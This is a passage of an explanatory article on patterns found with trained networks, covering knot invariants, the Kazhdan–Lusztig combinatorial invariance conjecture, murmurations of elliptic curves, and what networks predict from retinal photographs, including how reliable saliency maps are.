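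The two analyses also differ on which part of μ matters more. According to the re-analysis, Im μ was the most important input by the original saliency scores, while the KAN relied mostly on Re μ. The researchers then trained models on one part at a time and got 65.0% accuracy with Re μ alone and 43.8% with Im μ alone. They also found a formula that reaches 77.8% using only Re μ and λ. The mirror-image argument also supports the importance of Re μ, because without it the cusp measurements can't distinguish a knot from its mirror image.

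Saliency could miss this because an input can carry a lot of information even where a small change in it barely affects the output. For example, at μ = 1 + i and λ = 10, the derivative of the slope formula is exactly 0 with respect to Re μ and −5 with respect to Im μ. At this knot, saliency would give Re μ no importance, even though reversing its sign would reverse the sign of the slope. It is unknown whether this happened in the original network, but any such error did no harm, because all three measurements were on the list and the mathematicians used them all.

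The KAN was less successful at replacing the mathematicians. Left to itself, it produced long formulas full of sines and exponentials. Only when the researchers told it to look for a ratio of two polynomials did it find something similar to the slope:

4.76·λ·Re μ / (3.09·Im μ + 6.05·(Re μ)² + 3.54·(Im μ)²)

This predicts about as well as the slope, at 82.8%, but it has no evident geometric meaning and would have been a poor starting point for a proof. The researchers also knew what answer they hoped to find. In another experiment, they let KANs search for relations among all the invariants without naming the signature as the target. The search recovered the link between signature and cusp, along with two relations that mathematicians already knew, but found nothing new.

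Davies and colleagues make fairly modest claims for their method, which they call a "test bed for intuition." A mathematician who suspects that two things are related can find out within hours, on a machine with one graphics processor, without first guessing the form of the relation. They admit that the method needs large datasets and patterns that show up in examples small enough to calculate. They also point out that the simple connection they found had gone unnoticed in a heavily studied field.

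That last point is the best reply to Davis. The statistics would probably have worked, but apparently nobody had tried them on this question, and it is easier to choose a simple method once one knows the relation exists. The network gave the mathematicians a reason to keep looking and a short list of places to look. Davis accepts that such guidance is useful and gives the network more credit for the other half of the *Nature* paper, on representation theory.

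### A formula for the volume of a knot

Another network produced a formula that nobody has turned into a theorem. It concerns the *Jones polynomial*, an algebraic invariant that assigns each knot an expression in a variable t. For the figure-eight knot the expression is

J(t) = t⁻² − t⁻¹ + 1 − t + t²

Mathematicians have long suspected that such polynomials are related to the hyperbolic volume. Under the *volume conjecture*, an infinite sequence of more elaborate "coloured" Jones polynomials determines a knot's volume exactly. The ordinary Jones polynomial is only the first useful member of that sequence, and mathematicians had no obvious reason to expect much information about the volume from it alone. But Nathan Dunfield had noticed that, for one large class of knots, the volume rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of |J(−1)|. In 2019 a neural network predicted the volume from the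 whole polynomial with an average error of about 2.5%.

Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, tried to find out what the network had learned. Its input was a list of coefficients, which are hard to interpret one by one, so they trained new networks on the values of J(t) at many points on the unit circle (the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero). They scored these inputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with a total score of 1 at the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed.

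Only a few points received high scores, and they lay near −1. In one experiment, the network could do almost as well with a single point, e^(4πi/5), as with all the points it had been given: the error rose from 3.48% to 3.8%. Next, the researchers found that the network needed only the size of J at that point and not its direction in the complex plane. The problem had shrunk to one number in and one number out, so they could simply draw a graph. It looked like a logarithm. Fitting three constants, for a neighbouring point that had also scored well, gave

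vol ≈ 6.20·log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94

The formula's average error is 2.86% across all 1,701,913 hyperbolic knots with up to 16 crossings. A network trained on the same single number did slightly worse, with an error of 3.45%. A similar formula based on Dunfield's point, −1, gives 6.16%, and always guessing the average volume gives 11.97%. Little improvement is possible, because knots that share a Jones polynomial can have different volumes, typically about 3% apart.

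The formula's average error is low, but some of its predictions are very bad. For the figure-eight knot, |J(e^(3πi/4))| is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the formula gives a volume of 12.8. The true value is 2.03. The formula cannot give less than about 10.9 for any knot. This minimum barely affects the average error because about 82% of the knots in the dataset have exactly 16 crossings, and small knots are rare. The formula therefore describes a typical knot in this table and is not a law for all hyperbolic knots.

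Nobody has proved how large the error can become. Craven and colleagues give two curves that enclose every volume in their data, but those curves may not hold for knots with 17 crossings. The first slope conjecture also agreed with millions of knots before the braids refuted it. There is also no full explanation of why the formula works. Craven and colleagues look for one in Chern–Simons theory, a theory from quantum physics that also produces the Jones polynomial. They suggest that the formula works well at the points where a certain geometric contribution is present, but they describe the physics as unclear.

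Finding the formula probably did not require a network. In *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning*, Grünbaum (2022) took Dunfield's relation, replaced −1 with other points on the circle and fitted straight lines. For knots with up to 14 crossings, the value at e^(6πi/5), after a rescaling, had a correlation of 0.94 with the volume, compared with 0.74 for the value at −1. This point is the complex conjugate of e^(4πi/5), and |J| is the same at both, so Grünbaum had found one of the quantities that relevance propagation had picked out. Grünbaum knew of the earlier formula, so this was not a blind test, but the reasoning needs only Dunfield's observation and some trial and error.

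Grünbaum asks how the approximation could become a theorem, and whether that would need another invariant, as the slope needed the injectivity radius. An exact formula would need another invariant, because two knots can have the same Jones polynomial but different volumes. A proven limit on the error might not need one, but nobody has yet found such a limit for this formula.

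## What became of the other mathematical patterns found in trained networks?

The second half of the 2021 *Nature* paper is about permutations, the different orders a row of objects can take. A network helped mathematicians find a formula and prove one form of it. They also conjectured a stronger form, which would have settled a conjecture from the 1980s. An OpenAI model has since proved the 1980s conjecture, but the stronger formula does not follow from it.

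### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

In an arrangement of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, an inversion is a pair in which the larger number comes first, so 0213 has one inversion and 2301 has four. The arrangements can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each one. Arrangements with more inversions are placed higher, and a line joins two dots if swapping two numbers turns one arrangement into the other. The *Bruhat interval* between two arrangements consists of all the dots and lines on any downward route from the upper one to the lower one.

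In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig assigned a polynomial to every such pair of arrangements. These polynomials matter in representation theory, which uses matrices to study symmetry, because they govern the structure of several important families of its basic building blocks. They are laborious to calculate because the calculation starts from the arrangement with no inversions and works outwards, and each step may need any of the earlier results.

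Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval, so the graph would determine it even without the numbers beside the dots. This *combinatorial invariance conjecture* covers all Coxeter groups, a wide family of groups built from reflections. The best-known members are the groups of permutations, called the *symmetric groups*.

*Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The interval from 0213 to 2301 has a graph of ten dots, in layers of one, four, four and one, and its polynomial is 1 + q. The interval from 1032 to 3120 contains other arrangements, but its graph has the same shape and its polynomial is also 1 + q. Mathematicians already knew part of the connection between graph and polynomial, namely that the polynomial is 1 exactly when every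 dot has the same number of edges. Here the top and bottom dots have four edges and the others have three, so the polynomial can't be 1.

### What the network pointed to

Davies and colleagues trained a graph network, which gives each dot a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring dots. Its only inputs were the graph and the number of edges entering and leaving each dot, and it predicted the polynomial's coefficients one at a time. The data covered permutations of up to nine objects. Many intervals are near-duplicates with simple polynomials, so the team kept only one graph of each size for each distinct polynomial, which left 24,322 graphs for nine objects.

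The predictions were reasonably accurate, which suggested that the conjecture was true and that the rule might not be very complicated. The team then tried different ways of presenting the graph, and one based on a subgraph from earlier mathematical work made the predictions much more accurate.

The team next used gradient saliency to score the dots in each interval, kept those scoring in the top 1%, and looked at the edges among them. The network's input did not include the labels, but the mathematicians could look up which two numbers each edge swapped. Compared with the intervals as a whole, these salient subgraphs had a higher proportion of *extremal reflections* (swaps involving the smallest or largest number) and a lower proportion of swaps of consecutive numbers, such as 3 and 4. The pattern appeared in the predictions for the coefficients of q³ and q⁴ and persisted across ten retrainings.

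The comparison used random samples from the dataset rather than untrained networks, so it doesn't rule out that the network's design favoured certain edges from the start. This hardly matters for the mathematics, because the mathematicians had not expected extremal swaps to be special, and asking why they might be led them to a new way to divide an interval in two.

### One formula proved, another conjectured

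The interval from 0213 to 2301 shows the division clearly. Four of its arrangements start with 0, as the bottom one does: 0213, 0312, 0231 and 0321. Without the 0, they form an interval of permutations of three numbers. Two edges lead up from the bottom dot out of this group, to 2013 and 1203, and each swaps 0 with another number. These edges are two sides of a square whose fourth corner is 2103. Larger intervals can have more such edges, which then span a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hypercube. The *hypercube decomposition* is named after this shape.

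The formula first replaces the polynomial P with another that carries the same information:

P^∂ = (P(q) − q^ℓ·P(1/q)) / (1 − q)

where ℓ, the length of the interval, is the difference in inversions between top and bottom. It then says that

P^∂ = inductive piece + hypercube piece

The inductive piece uses the group with 0 in first place and polynomials already calculated for smaller intervals. In the example it is 1 + q. For the hypercube piece, one goes through every non-empty set of the edges leading out of the group. Each set has a far corner, and one takes the polynomial for the interval from that corner to the top and multiplies it by (q − 1) once for every edge after the first. The two single edges contribute 1 each and the pair contributes q − 1, for a total of 1 + q. Replacing q by 1/q and multiplying by q² turns this into q + q². Therefore

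P^∂ = (1 + q) + (q + q²) = 1 + 2q + q²

which is what the definition gives for P = 1 + q and ℓ = 3.

Blundell and colleagues proved that this works for every interval of permutations if one splits the interval according to the position of 0. But finding the 0 requires the labels, and the conjecture is about graphs without labels. The theorem therefore gives a new way to calculate the polynomials but doesn't settle combinatorial invariance.

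To get rid of the labels, the team stated the conditions that make the division work in terms of dots and edges alone. Any part of the graph that meets these conditions counts as a hypercube decomposition. Every interval of permutations has at least one, and many have others that don't depend on the position of 0. To the team's surprise, the formula seemed to give the right polynomial for all of them. They conjectured that it always does. If so, one could calculate the polynomial from an unlabelled graph using any hypercube decomposition, which would prove combinatorial invariance for permutations.

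The computational evidence is strong. By 2021 the team had checked all of the roughly three million intervals for permutations of up to seven objects, and more than 130,000 for permutations of eight or nine. By the following year they had checked over a million of the larger ones. The check of the smaller cases was exhaustive, unlike the early tests of the knot conjecture, so any counterexample must involve at least eight objects. The formula can't work for every Coxeter group, because the symmetries of the icosahedron give rise to an interval with no hypercube decomposition.

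Davis, who thought ordinary statistics would have been enough for the knots, credits deep learning with a much larger role in this result. That seems right, because the input here is a graph with up to 362,880 dots rather than a dozen measurements, and nobody knew which of its properties to measure. Davis still sees the work as a continuation of decades of experimental mathematics, in which computers help rule out bad conjectures, and doubts that many other problems would suit the method as well as this one does.

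### OpenAI's proof

Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz soon used hypercube decompositions to give a new proof of combinatorial invariance for lower intervals of permutations, those that start from the arrangement with no inversions. That case was already known from a different method. They also proved the conjecture for another class, elementary intervals. By May 2026, according to *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026), mathematicians had settled the conjecture for all intervals of permutations up to length 10.

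Another approach was to prove the conjecture one coefficient at a time. The constant term is always 1, so the coefficient of q is the first that can vary. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Barkley, Gaetz and Lam, 2026) proves that the shape of the interval determines this coefficient in every Coxeter group. It also proves the full conjecture for intervals up to length 6.

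On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One of the papers, dated 24 September, proves the combinatorial invariance conjecture. The proof overtook the work in *PatternMiner*, where Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had been narrowing down how the conjecture could fail at length 13.

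OpenAI's proof was the output of a model and was not read from the model's internals. Results from the 2021 network had suggested that the conjecture was true and had led people to a possible route to a proof, but two papers by specialists that discuss OpenAI's proof do not connect it with hypercube decompositions. One of them, Caselli and Marietti's *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026), describes an algorithm that calculates the polynomials for some intervals from their shape alone. Combinatorial invariance was their main reason for working on it, and they think the approach is worth having whatever the eventual status of the proof.

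Knowing that a graph determines a polynomial is different from having a good way to calculate that polynomial. The hypercube formula would provide one, and it is a stronger statement than combinatorial invariance. A proof of invariance settles the formula only if it works by proving the formula.

Invariance extends the proved case a little. Suppose an unlabelled graph has a hypercube decomposition, and the graph can be labelled with permutations so that the decomposition becomes the division by the position of 0. The theorem applies to the labelled graph, and since the polynomials don't depend on the labels, the formula must also be right for the original decomposition. But a graph may have decompositions that no labelling turns into this division, and invariance guarantees nothing for those.

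Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, study another conjecture that, like the hypercube formula, implies combinatorial invariance for an important class of Coxeter groups. The conjecture breaks an interval's paths into smaller families and predicts that the shape of each family determines its contribution to the polynomial. Esposito and colleagues describe it as still unsettled after OpenAI's release.

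### Murmurations of elliptic curves

The last mathematical case began with much simpler models. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1, and number theorists want to know which fractions solve it. This equation has infinitely many such solutions, including (3, 5), (5, 11) and (56, 419). The *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. It is 1 for this curve and 0 for any curve with only finitely many solutions.

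The rank can be very hard to find, so mathematicians look for clues in an easier problem. For a prime number p, they count the solutions when x and y are remainders after division by p, and define

a_p = p − number of solutions

For the curve above and p = 5, there are seven solutions, so a₅ = −2.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had found that standard classifiers could predict a curve's rank accurately from its values of a_p. This wasn't very surprising, because ever since Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer counted solutions by computer in the 1960s, number theorists had expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions for a typical prime, and so more negative values of a_p.

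In 2022, with Alexey Pozdnyakov, they looked for what the classifiers might be using. They took all the curves in a database whose *conductor*, a whole number that measures a curve's arithmetic complexity, lay in a range such as 7,500 to 10,000. For each prime p, they plotted the average of a_p over the curves of each rank. The old expectation explains why the averages for rank 1 started out below those for rank 0. But as p grew, the averages rose and fell in waves, and the two ranks changed places. The shapes reminded the team of flocks of starlings, so they called them *murmurations*.

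The classifiers contributed less than the graph network did. They gave people a reason to look, but anyone with a database of curves can compute the averages with simple arithmetic. The waves had probably gone unnoticed because the values for a single curve look like noise and few people had reason to group curves by conductor. Andrew Sutherland's larger calculations showed why the grouping matters. The position of the waves depends on the ratio of p to the conductor, so when curves with very different conductors are mixed, the peaks of some fall on the troughs of others.

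Nina Zubrilina proved the first major theorem about murmurations in 2023. It concerns modular forms, highly symmetric functions that have a coefficient for each prime. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form of weight 2, but most modular forms of weight 2 don't come from elliptic curves. Zubrilina averaged over this larger family, using a sign that plays the role of even or odd rank, and showed that the averages approach an explicit function of y, the ratio of the prime p to the conductor. The function contains a term with √(4y − r²) for every whole number r up to 2√y, so a new term enters when y passes 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on. Other mathematicians have proved similar results for further families, including Dirichlet characters, simpler objects that number theorists use to study primes.

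The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to elliptic curves, which are such a small part of the larger family that they could differ from its average. In 2025 Will Sawin and Sutherland proposed a formula for elliptic curves ordered by the size of the numbers in their equations instead of by conductor. Their formula for primes was a conjecture, and it agreed well with their data. They proved a related result that uses numbers without small prime factors in place of primes.

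## What can a model predict from a photograph of the retina?

In medicine, the evidence that a pattern is real has to come from patients, because no proof can settle the question. The best-known case concerns the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. A *fundus photograph*, taken through the pupil, shows the retina's arteries and veins, the pale disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the macula, which provides sharp central vision. Clinics take many of these photographs because diabetes can damage the retina.

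In 2018 a team at Google reported that neural networks could use photographs of the retina to estimate a person's age, sex, blood pressure and risk of a heart attack or similar event. If so, the photographs must contain information about all of these. Accurate predictions for new patients are enough to show this if they beat a suitable baseline, and for heart attacks the conclusion depends mostly on which baseline is used.

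### What Google's networks predicted

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained their networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Of these, 48,101 came from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers aged 40 to 69, and 236,234 from EyePACS, a US-based service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The team tested the networks on photographs from another 12,026 people in UK Biobank and 999 in EyePACS.

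The preprint *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) compares the networks' average errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average value for everyone. The table includes HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months.

| Quantity | Network's average error | Baseline's average error | Reduction |
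|---|---|---|---|
| Age, UK Biobank (years) | 3.26 | 7.06 | 54% |
| Age, EyePACS (years) | 3.42 | 8.48 | 60% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 | 22% |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 6.42 | 7.83 | 18% |
| HbA1c (percentage points) | 1.39 | 1.67 | 17% |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 9% |

The network predicted age well. Its blood pressure estimates were much less accurate and levelled off above about 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the highest pressures, which are the most dangerous. Its HbA1c estimates were barely better than guessing the average (R² = 0.09).

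The team measured performance on yes-or-no questions with the *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The network scored 0.97 for predicting sex in both test groups and 0.71 for predicting whether a person currently smoked.

These tests used new patients but not independent cohorts, because each test group came from the same programme as some of the training data. The tests did not show whether the results would hold elsewhere.

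### How much of this was new?

Poplin and colleagues described the factors they predicted as "not previously thought to be present or quantifiable in retinal images". Doctors already knew that some of these factors were present, so for those the description holds only if they were not thought to be quantifiable. The preprint mentions that high blood pressure can visibly damage the retina, and it cites studies from 2006 that linked the width and branching of retinal vessels to deaths from heart disease.

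Later work had strengthened that link. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people with narrower small arteries and wider small veins in the retina were more likely to develop high blood pressure within ten years. It also cites a study linking the same pattern to strokes in both sexes and to coronary heart disease in women. Researchers had also described how the retina and optic disc change with age. The advance for age and blood pressure was therefore that a model could estimate a number for an individual from a single photograph, without anyone measuring the vessels.

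The surprising result was that a model could predict sex. Ophthalmologists have been looking into living eyes since the mid-1800s, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), and they had never learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Some features of the retina, including the shape of the macula and the optic nerve, do differ between the sexes on average. But these differences are small and the sexes overlap a lot, so no one would have expected an AUROC of 0.97. The claim of novelty holds up well here, though it is only a claim that a difference exists and doesn't identify the difference.

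### Does the heart prediction go beyond age?

UK Biobank also recorded who later had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack. Among the people in the test group with no earlier event, 105 had one within five years of their photograph. A network given only the photograph predicted these events with an AUROC of 0.70.

Age alone gave 0.66, and so did systolic blood pressure alone. Age, blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking together gave 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raised this to 0.73. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, also gave 0.72, and adding the network's prediction to it made no difference. The uncertainty is large because there were so few events. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 0.74 for the network and 0.61 to 0.71 for age alone.

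The network could estimate age very well and the other four factors to some extent. A network that only made these estimates and combined them sensibly might score between 0.66 and 0.72. So the result is what one would expect if the photograph contained no information about the heart beyond the familiar risk factors. It isn't evidence of additional information, though it doesn't rule it out.

A made-up example shows how well a model can predict heart attacks from age alone. Suppose 5,000 people are 45 years old and 5,000 are 65, and that 1% of the younger group (50 people) and 4% of the older group (200 people) have a heart attack within five years. A network that can only tell older retinas from younger ones labels every 65-year-old "high risk". The high-risk group then has four times as many heart attacks as the rest, or 80% of the total.

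To find the AUROC, one pairs each person who had a heart attack with each person who did not. In 40.6% of the pairs, the first person is 65 and the second is 45, so the network ranks them correctly. In another 49.5% both are the same age, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is

0.406 + 0.495 / 2 ≈ 0.65

which is close to what age achieved in UK Biobank. Among people of the same age, this network would be no better than a coin toss. A doctor who knows the patient's date of birth would learn nothing from it.

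Gerrits and colleagues looked for this problem in real data, using 12,000 photographs of 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank. The clearest case was testosterone. Their network predicted its level in the blood with an R² of 0.54, but men have far more testosterone than women, so a network can do well by recognising sex and giving the typical level for that sex. When the team trained separate networks on women and men, R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04. A network trained on a random half of the data, with both sexes included, still reached 0.48, so the smaller amount of data did not explain the drop.

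The network did better on systolic blood pressure, which it predicted with an R² of 0.40, higher than that of a straight-line fit on age and sex. R² was 0.44 when the network was trained on women alone and 0.19 when it was trained on men alone. Within age groups, R² was between 0.23 and 0.30 for people under 50 but only 0.04 for those over 50, although the over-50 group had just 152 people. Gerrits and colleagues conclude that age and sex explain part of the result but not all of it, and their figures support this, at least for younger people. For many other quantities, the straight-line fit did better than the network.

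They did not run these checks for smoking, because its AUROC of 0.78 fell below their cut-off. The checks would have been useful, since smoking can also be closely tied to sex. In the South Korean data used in *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (Kim, Noh and colleagues, 2020), 91% of the people with a history of smoking were men, compared with 54% of a healthy comparison group who had never smoked. A classifier that recognised only sex would reach an AUROC of about 0.68 for smoking on that data. Smoking rates differ less between the sexes in many other countries, so this figure is not enough to dismiss Google's 0.71, but it shows why 0.5 is too low a baseline.

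### Do the predictions hold in other populations?

Predictions of age and sex have held up almost everywhere researchers have tried them. In Qatar, with four photographs per person, the average error for age was 2.78 years and the AUROC for sex was 0.97. Kim and colleagues trained a model on healthy South Koreans and got an average error for age of 3.06 years in other healthy people. The error was larger for people with high blood pressure (3.46 years) or diabetes (3.55 years). The AUROC for sex was above 0.96 in every group. Age was harder to estimate in older people. In the healthy group, the average error was 2.60 years for people aged 30 to 59 and 4.96 years for those 60 and over.

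Kim and colleagues also took differences in R² between groups as a sign that disease changes the retina in other ways than ageing does. For example, R² for age was 0.92 in healthy people but only 0.75 in people with high blood pressure. Their conclusion may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. R² depends on how much the ages in a group vary, and they varied less among the people with high blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 9.7 years instead of 15.8. Even if the network had been as accurate for them as for healthy people, R² would have dropped to about 0.79.

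*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) predicted the sex of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore with an AUROC of 0.94. The network did better for people under 65 (0.96) than for older people (0.90), and slightly worse for Indian participants than for the others. *The German National Cohort* (2026) compared seven network designs on German photographs. All seven estimated age to within about 3 years and systolic blood pressure to within about 11 mmHg on average, so neither result depends on a particular design.

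In most of these studies, researchers trained a new network on local photographs. This confirms that retinas contain the information, but a hospital that wants to use a finished network needs to know whether it works on patients unlike those in its training data. *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs* (Rim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 236,257 photographs from seven Asian and European cohorts. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 47 measurements, such as height, cholesterol and markers of liver function.

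They reported several new successes, but most of these predictions were less accurate in outside cohorts. R² for muscle mass fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in the one outside cohort that had measured it. For height it fell from 0.42 to between 0.08 and 0.28. For creatinine, a muscle waste product that doctors use to assess the kidneys, it fell from 0.38 to between 0.01 and 0.26. The European cohort had the lowest scores. Another 37 of the 47 measurements could not be predicted well in any outside cohort.

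The new successful predictions also need to be tested within each sex, a test that the prediction of testosterone failed. Muscle mass, height, body weight and creatinine all tend to be higher in men, so a network could predict each of them partly by recognising sex. In the Qatari data, the prediction of body fat was much weaker within each sex, with an R² of 0.23 among women and 0.07 among men, compared with 0.43 overall.

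### Retinal risk scores in 2026

Better evidence on heart disease requires more cardiovascular events and a direct comparison with standard risk scores, and few early studies had both. *Prediction of cardiovascular markers and diseases using retinal fundus images*, a review of 24 studies published between 2018 and 2023, found only four that compared a network with a common risk score in people followed over time. Three of the four reported an improvement. About a fifth of the 24 tested their models on outside data.

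Reti-CVD, which the South Korean company Mediwhale sells as Dr. Noon CVD, has the most evidence of any retinal score. Its developers trained the network to predict calcium in the heart's arteries, measured by CT scan, instead of heart attacks. Calcium is a sign of diseased arteries and is much more common than a heart attack, so the network has more examples to learn from. It also becomes more common with age, so age is still a confounder.

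*Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* (Thakur, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on 49,611 people from UK Biobank, 3,472 of whom had a cardiovascular event within ten years. Four of the seven authors work for Mediwhale. The paper compared the score with QRISK3, a British calculator that uses age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and medical history. The two ranked people by risk about equally well, with a C-index (a version of the AUROC that accounts for when events happen) of 0.64 for the photograph and 0.65 for QRISK3. The score could still be useful because it doesn't require a blood test.

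To test whether the photograph adds anything to QRISK3, the team divided people into three bands by their QRISK3 result. In each band, those with a high retinal score had more events than the others. The difference was 3.4 percentage points in the band below 7.5%, 4.1 points between 7.5% and 10%, and 5.0 points from 10% upwards. The lowest and highest bands are wide, so the retinal score may have picked out the older people in each. That explanation is less convincing for the narrow middle band. The difference there is the best sign so far that the photograph contains information that QRISK3 lacks, although an analysis that also held age constant would be stronger evidence.

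The extra information would change few decisions. British guidelines recommend offering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when the ten-year risk is 10% or more. Among the 8,215 people with a high retinal score but a QRISK3 result below 10%, 7.7% had an event, so the group as a whole was still below the threshold. Thakur and colleagues call the added value modest.

Rho, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, reach a similar conclusion after reviewing the earlier studies, most of which came from one research group. The study that supported the score's approval in South Korea followed 1,106 people, only 33 of whom had an event. Another study found that the score usually agreed with standard calculators about who was at raised risk. This is weak evidence, because those calculators rely heavily on age, and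 a network that detects age will tend to agree with them. Zakaria, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification*, also provide only this weak evidence, since they compared the score with an American calculator in 1,461 adults in Dubai but did not follow them to see who fell ill.

Some support comes from outside this group. *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (2025) used a different network for people with type 2 diabetes. The network performed about as well as a clinical risk score, and its output still predicted cardiovascular events after the researchers accounted for clinical and genetic risk. Foundation models for retinal images now also predict cardiovascular outcomes, and they need the same comparison with age and standard scores.

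On 27 November 2026, Mediwhale announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its cardiovascular software. According to *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026), it is the first retinal tool with US clearance for predicting ten-year cardiovascular risk. The company used the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require evidence that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks. When Rho and colleagues reviewed the field in July, no randomised trial had tested whether retinal tools improve these outcomes.

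## Which parts of the retina does the model use?

Google's networks could tell men's retinas from women's almost perfectly, but this accuracy doesn't show how the retinas differ. Poplin and colleagues mapped where in the photographs the information lay. Other groups have since looked for visible signs of sex and found a few real differences, but these explain only part of the networks' accuracy.

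### How Google's team made its maps

The maps came from *soft attention*, in which a network assigns a weight to each location in a photograph, much as a transformer does for the items in a sequence. According to the supplement by Poplin and colleagues, the network shrank a 587-by-587-pixel photograph to a 73-by-73 grid and gave each cell one weight, so each weight covers a block about eight pixels wide in the original photograph.

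The team trained smaller, less powerful networks just for the maps, one for each factor, instead of using the networks that made the accurate predictions. The maps can therefore show which parts of the retina contain information about age or sex that a network can use, but the main networks may have relied on other parts.

Three ophthalmologists rated 100 maps for each factor. They saw the maps in random order, without knowing what each was meant to explain, and ticked every structure that a map highlighted. They could also tick "non-specific", for instance when a map was uniform or highlighted only the round border of the photograph. The table shows how often they agreed on each answer.

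| Factor | Vessels | Optic disc | Non-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The two rows for blood pressure are hard to reconcile. The main network predicted diastolic pressure almost as well as systolic pressure (R² of 0.32 and 0.36), and the two tend to rise together, so one would expect the network to use the same vessels for both. The network could barely predict HbA1c, yet 78% of the HbA1c maps highlighted vessels, so a clear map doesn't show that the prediction is good. The preprint also has no ratings of maps from untrained networks, which might highlight vessels simply because vessels stand out from the background.

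Even a correct map gives only a location. If the map for sex highlights the optic disc, the disc might be larger, more oval or sharper-edged in men, the vessels might leave it at a different angle, or the surrounding tissue might have a different colour. The distance from the disc to the macula might also differ, in which case a map could highlight both places even if each looked the same in men and women. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, therefore treat such maps as a source of hypotheses rather than an explanation.

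### Can saliency maps in medicine be trusted?

The location may also be wrong. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight common saliency methods on chest X-rays. They used 10,675 images from a dataset on collapsed lungs and 14,863 from one on pneumonia, both of which include outlines of the diseased area.

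They scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the diseased pixels and nothing else. For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained to draw the outlines scored 0.40. The team also tried using the average of other patients' outlines as the map for every patient. This average scored 0.14 without any information about the patient in question, and only one of the eight methods, XRAI, clearly beat it. The same was true for pneumonia.

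XRAI, however, failed the test with random weights because its maps changed too little when the team randomised the whole network. Five methods failed this test on collapsed lungs, and two failed it on pneumonia. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed on both conditions.

In another test, the team trained two networks of the same design separately and compared their maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, compared with 0.98 for the networks that drew outlines. None of the eight methods passed every test.

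The location score can penalize a faithful map for highlighting something outside the diseased area that the network does use. The eight methods also didn't include soft attention, so these results don't show that Google's maps were wrong. They do show that a map needs testing before anyone relies on it, even just to identify a location.

### Measuring features that doctors already knew

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, measured the retina directly instead of studying a network. They photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, all healthy Japanese volunteers with an average age of 26, and took 39 measurements from each photograph. These included the colour at eight places around the optic disc, the disc's shape and the angles of the main vessels.

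A logistic regression predicted each person's sex by combining seven measurements into a probability. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, which the paper calls an accuracy of 77.9%, although AUROC is not the share of people classified correctly. The team made each prediction with a formula fitted to the other 111 people.

The clearest difference was in colour. The team measured redness as R / (R + G + B), the red share of the total brightness. On the side of the disc nearest the temple, the averages give

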